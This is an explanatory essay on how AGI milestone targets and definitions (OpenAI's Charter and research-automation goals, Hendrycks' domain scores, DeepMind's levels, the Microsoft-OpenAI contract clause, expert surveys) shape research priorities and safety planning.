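# How AGI milestone targets shape research planning and safety work

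## What a milestone target is and how it can change behaviour

A milestone target is a described level of AI capability that someone sets out to reach, often by a stated date. Companies, governments and researchers all set them. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People use milestones to steer research and schedule safety work, and some now want to use them to decide when development should slow down. Whether setting these targets makes AI more or less dangerous is an open question.

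Many milestone targets are steps toward *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive work. Definitions differ on how wide that range is and which humans the AI must match. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

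The milestones that currently worry safety researchers most concern *AI R&D automation*, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. When AI helps build its successors, the process is called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. People use the term loosely. "Full" RSI means that AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term in nearly this sense, for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to any AI that speeds up AI research, and such AI already exists.

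### Forecast, target, threshold, deadline

A milestone is only a description, such as "an AI that can carry out a research project alone", and people can use the same milestone in quite different ways.

| Role | How the sentence could run | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (what will happen) | "An AI will probably carry out research projects alone before 2029." | Events turn out otherwise. |
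| Target (what someone aims for) | "We will build an AI that carries out research projects alone." | The developer falls short or changes its plans. |
| Threshold (what triggers an action) | "Once an AI can carry out a research project alone, we will log and review all its work." | The AI gets there and nobody notices, or nobody acts. |
| Deadline (a date on any of these) | "By March 2028." | The date comes before the people are ready, or long after they needed to be. |

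In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast at least a 60% chance that an AI model would train its own successor from start to finish before 2029, Axios reported, which is harder than running one project. Predicting something does not mean wanting it to happen. Two months later, Clark signed a statement asking for the means to slow such work down.

OpenAI's goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes this as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously, which is close to the milestone in the table. The Information, reporting the same announcement, called the date a "very specific prediction". Targets and predictions are easy to confuse because a developer that sets a target usually also believes it can meet it. But outsiders can only check a prediction,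 whereas OpenAI can change when it reaches the milestone by spending more or less on the work. Setting a target can therefore help make the matching forecast come true.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which links capability levels to safeguards, includes a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace is harder than it sounds because the gains multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, AI advances by the equivalent of a 9-fold scale-up, and a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold one. Both conditions require much more than an AI completing a single project. Anthropic allows that earlier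 or more measurable thresholds may be sensible, and an AI completing a project alone would be a natural candidate for one.

Whether any AI has already reached the milestone depends on what "alone" means. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents built on Claude, its AI model, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result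 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Fortune (2026) made a similar distinction about who chooses the problem when it described OpenAI's goals. The "research intern" that OpenAI says it already has works on well-defined tasks under human direction, while the researcher due in 2028 would set its own research questions. The milestone was reached in April 2026 if humans may choose the problem, but is still ahead if the AI must choose it, so anyone who ties a safeguard to the milestone has to say which reading they mean.

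### How a target can raise or lower risk

Managers use targets to decide what to fund. OpenAI announced its goals in October 2025 alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* relays a report from MIT Technology Review that OpenAI refocused its entire research operation on the automated researcher. This account is second-hand, but it fits what one would expect from a serious target. The danger is that managers move people and chips away from safety work, or that a safety test becomes the last obstacle to meeting a deadline.

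Milestone targets can also encourage safety work when the targets themselves are about safety. Anthropic now publishes plans for security and alignment work (alignment means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) and publicly grades its own progress against them. It wants these goals to act as a "forcing function", though it says they are not hard commitments. OpenAI argues instead that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. That is true, but the benefit depends on how much of the system's time the company gives to safety, which a target for building the system does not specify.

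A company that announces a target date also lets its competitors know that it thinks the milestone is feasible and roughly how long they have. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which every player would be better off if all held back, yet each gains by pressing on whatever the others do. Short leads add to this pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic has already responded to competition by dropping a pledge to stop training at a set threshold unless it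 could be certain of safety. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition can also spread good habits, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm. Recruits and customers can only reward what they can see, so competition might spread published safety targets but probably not quiet internal precautions. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

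A dated milestone helps safety researchers decide what to work on first. If they expect AI to run research projects unsupervised by a certain date, they can work out what has to exist by then, such as tools for reviewing its output or tests for deception, and start on whatever will take longest. These plans depend on the forecast, and forecasts in this field change. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. Reaching 160 hours, or four working weeks, would take a little under four doublings, which is about 15 months at the newer rate and 26 at the older one. If the newer rate holds, a team that planned on the older one would have its safeguards ready about 11 months late. A date that is too early does less obvious harm, but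 it can push researchers into quick fixes when they have time for better ones.

Finally, a milestone can give several parties a common point at which to act. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. An agreed milestone could be the trigger, and each company would then know that the others were also holding back, which removes much of the reason to defect. However, the parties can also treat a future milestone as permission to go as fast as possible until they reach it, and they may disagree about when they have.

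Observers may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when they are judging only one company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the same week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Rival companies and governments would probably find it harder to agree than these fairly friendly parties, and Anthropic itself points out that a training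 run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A shared trigger therefore seems to need an independent party to decide when it has been met.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Developers report that AI is already speeding up their research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set priorities and judge results, and the company warns that the overall pace of progress will probably not rise in proportion to such figures.

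The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

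Cotra reasons that AI capability grows with computing power and better algorithms, and that only algorithmic progress has sped up. If the doubling in overall pace is real, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, then speeding up algorithms by a factor of *s* requires speeding up labour by a factor of *s*², or roughly four to nine. She raises this to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. She worries more that the speed-up could compound, since faster research yields better AI, which speeds up research again. The gaps between milestones would then shrink, and a developer that had planned a separate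 safeguard for each might reach several milestones at once.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development.

### The kinds of evidence

An ideal test would compare how safely two developers behave when they have the same staff, money, chips and rivals, but only one has a milestone target. No study makes that comparison. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which is informative about the pace of research but cannot isolate the effect of a target on it.

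The existing evidence is more indirect. Surveys record when researchers expect a milestone, and can show how much the answer depends on the wording, but they don't show how researchers act on those expectations. Formal models work out what competitors would do if they all knew where the finishing line was, under assumptions that the modeller chooses. Laboratory experiments can assign goals at random, so they are good at showing cause and effect, but only with small stakes and over short periods. Earlier technology programmes had target dates and high stakes, but each ran only once, with many other factors at work.

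The AI companies' record is the most directly relevant evidence on this question, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Companies decide what outsiders see. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Companies also choose their own targets, and they tend to pick ones they already think they can reach. When a company announces a milestone and then makes fast progress towards it, the target may have sped up the work, or the company may have announced it because it already expected to reach it.

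## How roadmaps define human-level and superhuman AI

People who aim for AGI have measured it in at least five ways: by the jobs an AI could do, its scores on tests of mental ability, its rank among human workers, its progress through a sequence of stages, and how much AI research it could take over. Microsoft and OpenAI also wrote AGI into a contract worth billions of dollars. The same system can qualify as AGI by some of these measures and not by others, so two research managers who both say they are building AGI may fund quite different work.

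Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology to describe systems that rival the human brain and could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001.

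The early roadmaps came mostly from academics. In 2012 Sam Adams and colleagues published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposed seven test scenarios. In one, an AI would learn what a preschool child learns, and in another it would make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They thought researchers could make progress by several routes, so they did not insist on one order. The AI Roadmap Institute, which the Prague company GoodAI set up in 2016, collected roadmaps from different groups and tried to put them into a common format for comparison. AI companies have since written most of the influential definitions.

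### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed a similar test in 2005. His "employment test" would require an AI to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, with progress measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's test can therefore track partial progress, whereas the Charter defines only an endpoint. The Charter also sets a higher standard for each job, because the machine has to do it better than people.

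It is hard to tell when an AI would meet that definition. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and an AI that took over programming and finance would cover a far larger share of wages than of occupations. "Work" may or may not include physical jobs such as plumbing. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as an AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as or better than a human. This version leaves out physical work and requires the AI only to match people, while the Charter requires it to outperform them, so an AI could meet Fortune's version years before it met the Charter's.

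*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, raises other problems with definitions of this kind. Some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. More seriously, economic value appears only after people put a system to use, and laws, ethical concerns or social attitudes can delay that use for years after the system is able to do the work. The paper argues that a definition should depend on what a system could do. Safety planners have a further reason to agree, since a developer might keep a very capable AI in-house to do research, where it would earn nothing and replace few workers.

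### Mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...", without reference to jobs. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of human test results by looking for groups of tasks on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. The paper derives ten domains from the theory, attaches test tasks to the narrow abilities, and scores each domain out of 10. An AI that scores all 100 points is an AGI.

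| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what they learn from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Developers can work around it by having the model reread a lot of text in every session, but the paper argues that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. GPT-5 is no longer near the frontier, so its total of 57 reflects the state of AI in October 2025, not today.

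This definition is harder to game than the Charter's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits it with fixing the domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favourable subset. The paper also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether an AI may pass by responding to prompts or has to act unprompted. An AI might therefore score 100 without being able to run a project by itself.

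None of the ten scored domains is programming, the skill AI companies now rely on most. Mathematics stops at calculus, so a system that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points as a very good student. Yet full marks require mastery of every domain, which most university graduates could not achieve. The domains may also suit machines poorly, because psychologists grouped the tasks by how performance varies among people, and an AI's strengths and weaknesses may not cluster in the same way.

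*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domain scores, because an exceptional score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that an AI with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### Rank among people

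Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on two scales. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so it may perform well above that level on a few.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
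| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

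Morris and colleagues use the table to compare other definitions of AGI, placing most earlier ones at "Competent" but OpenAI's at "Exceptional". A system that most researchers would once have called AGI could therefore be two levels short of OpenAI's goal.

To count as general, a system also needs *metacognitive* skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues do not say whether an AI would qualify for Level 2 if it beat the median skilled adult on nearly every task but could not learn a new one. It would meet the standard on "most tasks", as Level 2 requires, but would lack a skill they call a key prerequisite for generality.

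In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns, "narrow" and "general". As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their objection, the columns leave no room for anything in between. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This would help with systems that can handle a whole profession but nothing outside it, which the two-column scheme has to label either narrow or general.

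In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Morris and Legg, replaced the single level with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions), and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty with tasks it has never seen, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and report what percentage of them the system beats. An independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. The team illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems. They set no score at which AGI begins, but they say that a system behind humans in any one faculty lacks human generality.

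The comparison group has changed as well. The 2023 framework compared an AI that wrote software with adults who could program. The 2026 sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, most of whom cannot program, so even a mediocre AI programmer would beat the median. The new group makes more sense for faculties that everyone uses, such as attention or social cognition. But it makes "better than the median human" a much easier milestone to meet for specialist skills, and a manager who moved from the older framework to the newer one might see a jump in progress even if the AI had not improved.

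Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many existing good tests are also public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Tools complicate testing too, because an AI with a search engine can answer history questions without remembering any history, but removing the tools would give a poor picture of the product that people use. They suggest testing the whole system and giving the human participants the same tools.

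All the definitions so far concern what an AI can do. Burnell and colleagues' framework does not cover a system's *propensities*, such as its willingness to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values, which they treat as a separate subject. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which an AI acquires skills can matter for safety, for example if a system becomes expert in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. A profile of the system's abilities might show this imbalance, which would not be visible in a single level or total.

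### Stages and the automation of research

In July 2024 Bloomberg reproduced an internal OpenAI document that divided progress into five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

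The list is easy to remember and gives managers a rough idea of what to build next, but it is a weak measure. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that it doesn't specify where AGI falls, even though AGI is central to OpenAI's mission. Level 5 seems well beyond any one person's abilities, since no individual can do the work of a whole company. The levels can also overlap. Anthropic's Claude agents, which ran their own safety experiments as a team, showed some features of Levels 3, 4 and 5 at once, though nobody would have trusted them to run a company.

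Other schemes depend more on who builds the AI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels, from "Embryonic" to "Ultimate". Level 2 systems can replace people in many tasks but still take human effort to create, and Ultimate AGI is beyond that point.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes this its main concern. It uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder fully automates software engineering at an AI company. People may still decide what to build and which experiments to run.
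- A Superhuman AI Researcher is as good as the top human AI researchers and fully automates AI R&D, including those decisions.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AI company can assess the first two milestones without settling what general intelligence is. It can ask whether its programmers, and later its researchers, still contribute anything that the AI could not. People may dispute the answer, but the question is about one workplace with known staff and tasks.

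Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the automation of research as separate from AGI. Their "Recursive AI" is close to full recursive self-improvement, and they say that it and other strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. Using AGI as the trigger for safeguards against runaway AI research is therefore risky, because an AI could be narrow by their definition and still excel at AI research.

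Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Morris and colleagues define it as a general system that outperforms all humans. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom and require it to *greatly* exceed human performance in virtually all domains. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI that outperformed humans by a small margin would meet the first definition but not the second. A government that wanted to ban superintelligence, or a company that wanted to build it, would have to specify how large the margin must be.

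### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft and OpenAI had to define AGI because money depended on it. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, observes that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

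By 2023 the companies had a more concrete definition of AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that their agreement kept the test of commercially valuable work and also required OpenAI's systems to be capable of generating the maximum returns owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. At the time OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit is a poor sign of general intelligence, since the iPhone has also made billions. Profits also depend on prices and competitors, so a price war could have delayed "AGI" without changing what any AI could do.

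According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so a later declaration would have let Microsoft keep its rights for longer.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would now last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not publishing the panel's criteria or naming its members, which left outsiders unable to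 tell how independent it would be.

The panel did not keep this role for long. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is a reasonable inference because the main payments and the licence now run to fixed dates, but the announcement does not mention AGI or what happens to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

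OpenAI said the new terms offer greater predictability. It also had commercial reasons to want them, above all the freedom to use other cloud providers, so the amendment doesn't prove that a capability milestone can never work in a contract. But both companies had expert staff, good lawyers and access to the models, and they still chose calendar dates after trying a public definition, a profit test and a panel.

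### One system under three definitions

An AI could write software and prove theorems better than almost any human but learn poorly on the job. It might read instructions well yet learn almost nothing about a company in its first month there.

An AI that is good at programming and mathematics but can't learn on the job probably fails the Charter's test. Those skills are valuable but make up a small part of all paid work, and most other jobs depend on things people learn while doing them, such as which customers need careful handling and how the manager likes reports written. A research manager aiming for the Charter's definition should find out which missing skill blocks the most paid work. Learning on the job is a strong candidate. So is any skill that would let the AI take over a large existing market, such as customer service, even if researchers learn little about intelligence from developing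 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues' score is more precise, and the incentive it creates is less obvious. Suppose the system gets 10 points for mathematics, 1 for long-term memory storage and 8 in each of the other eight domains. Its total is 10 + 1 + 64 = 75, so it is not an AGI. Suppose also that the manager can fund only one of two projects. The first would raise memory storage from 1 to 8, for a total of 82. The second would raise four of the 8s to 10, for a total of 83. A manager who cares only about the total would choose the second project and leave the system's worst weakness unchanged.

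The manager would choose differently using the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores as fractions and takes the tenth root, so that one very low score pulls down the whole result. The system would then start at 66%. Better memory storage would raise it to 82%, while the four smaller improvements would raise it only to 73%. A system with no memory storage would score zero however good its other abilities were, and GPT-5 would also score zero. The geometric mean may penalize a system too heavily if it has found a good workaround. But a manager using it would work on the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most important.

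Under the AI Futures Project's definition, the same system may already be an Automated Coder, depending largely on how much the company has written down. If its engineers have documented their code well, the AI can read what it needs at the start of each session, and forgetting does little harm. If only the engineers know half of what it needs, the company still depends on them. The manager would therefore pay for better documentation and for tools that pass notes between sessions. The manager would then work on research judgement, which the system needs to become a Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone might also fix the memory problem, but only if it hindered research.

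A system 25 points short of AGI on one scale might already have automated a company's programming. A safety team that planned to tighten its controls "at AGI" would then do so only after that automation had happened.

### Is AGI a good research goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think that better definitions will not solve the problem. They describe six traps in setting research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

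- *Illusion of Consensus*: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal when they do not.
- *Supercharging Bad Science*: vague concepts lead to vague hypotheses that no experiment could refute, and researchers can present exploratory findings as if they had predicted them.
- *Presuming Value-Neutrality*: researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it involves social or ethical choices, such as which abilities deserve to count as intelligence.
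- *Goal Lottery*: money, prestige or luck decides which goals researchers adopt. The paper's examples include OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of top benchmark scores.
- *Generality Debt*: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do, and the decision costs more later.
- *Normalized Exclusion*: the people who set the goals leave out other disciplines, the communities that the technology affects, and researchers without huge computing budgets.

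The Illusion of Consensus is the best supported of the six traps. The imagined programmer gets three different verdicts, and the public read one definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter while a private agreement contained another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that developers can exploit such differences, leaving outsiders to believe that a system has met one goal when it has met another. The agreement shows how that could happen, but also that the parties with money at stake noticed the ambiguity and tried to remove it. Researchers can do the same by saying which definition they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoided this trap by examining the disagreements openly. The illusion is therefore a serious problem for press releases and policy debates, but a smaller one inside a research team that has written down its goal.

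Generality Debt is harder to avoid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to the variety of data, and criticize most papers for not choosing one. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 look like an example of this debt. Scores rose in seven of the ten domains between the two models, but memory storage stayed at zero, and developers compensated by having models reread long texts. This let them keep calling the models general while putting off work on memory storage.

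The same scores also count against the argument. OpenAI's models improved in seven domains in about two years without any agreement on what generality means, so putting off that question did not prevent substantial progress. The scores also do not show that the pursuit of AGI caused the neglect of memory. Continual learning may just be difficult, and a developer with ten separate, well-specified goals might have failed at it too. Settling the matter would require comparing developers that pursued AGI with similar ones that pursued narrower goals, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not do.

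Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that milestones can be precise even if the final goal is vague. Morris and colleagues modelled their AGI levels on the standard levels of driving automation, which regulators and engineers can use without agreeing on what perfect driving would be. They want each level to have its own tests and list of risks. Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks are even more specific. One tests whether an AI keeps applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. A manager can fund work on that task and an outsider can check the results, even if they define AGI differently.

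Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say they cannot rule out this reply, but they give three reasons for rejecting it. First, people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with the paper's call for many specific goals. Second, the word attracts too much hype for careful definitions to control. Third, researchers who pursue AGI often stop considering whether the technology helps anyone. The first reason is the strongest, because money and computing power that go to one large goal are not available for others. The second is plausible, but it is mainly an argument about public communication, and a company could drop the word and keep its milestones.

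The reply works best where the definitions agree. Learning from experience appears in Hendrycks and colleagues' domains and in both Google DeepMind frameworks, so a milestone for it is a safe choice under any of them. The reply works less well for programming, which gets no points of its own from Hendrycks and colleagues, some credit under the Charter, and nearly all the credit under the Automated Coder milestone. A manager cannot work out from the vague goal how much to spend on programming, so the decision is likely to follow commercial pressure, which is the Goal Lottery again. For safeguards, this favours milestones that make sense without reference to AGI, such as "The AI can replace our programming staff". That milestone is still open to dispute, but it makes it much clearer what people should watch for.

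## What surveys and forecasts show about milestone wording

Researchers' estimates of how far off human-level AI is can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. The best evidence comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invited people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues and offered each of them $50 to take part. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitations kept the subject vague so that people with strong views about AI would be no more likely to reply than others. The researchers also checked for this kind of bias and found no large effect.

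### All tasks or all occupations

Most questions went to a random subset of the sample. One group of 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A group of 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. The dates below are where the average curve crosses 10% and 50%, not the median respondent's dates.

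| Survey year | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents put the all-occupations milestone 69 years after the all-tasks milestone. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. For comparison, the all-tasks date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

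Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The two questions differed in their preambles as well as in the words "tasks" and "occupations", so the gap is an effect of the whole question. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. (Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer.) Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or ignored the instruction about adoption.

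Another comparison in the same survey is cleaner because the milestone's definition was identical and respondents were randomly assigned to one of two question formats. Half saw fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half saw fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For the all-tasks milestone, people who supplied years put a 50% chance 17 years away, and people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to produce the headline date of 2047.

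The forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. But the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the technology and the sample changed a great deal over that period, so it probably still exists.

### A panel from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. In this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and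 the median superforecaster's was 2047.

This definition avoids the confusion about physical work. But panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, assuming that happens before 2100. The median expert gave agreement before 2100 an 80% chance. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), and would not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. A footnote in the same post instead describes the milestone as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but readers could take 2050 as the date for either.

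An earlier round of the panel shows how summarising a forecast can change its meaning. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, presented the average answer for "rapid" as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) correctly objected that the expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. If every panelist were sure that exactly 23% would vote for "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of "rapid" winning a majority would be zero.

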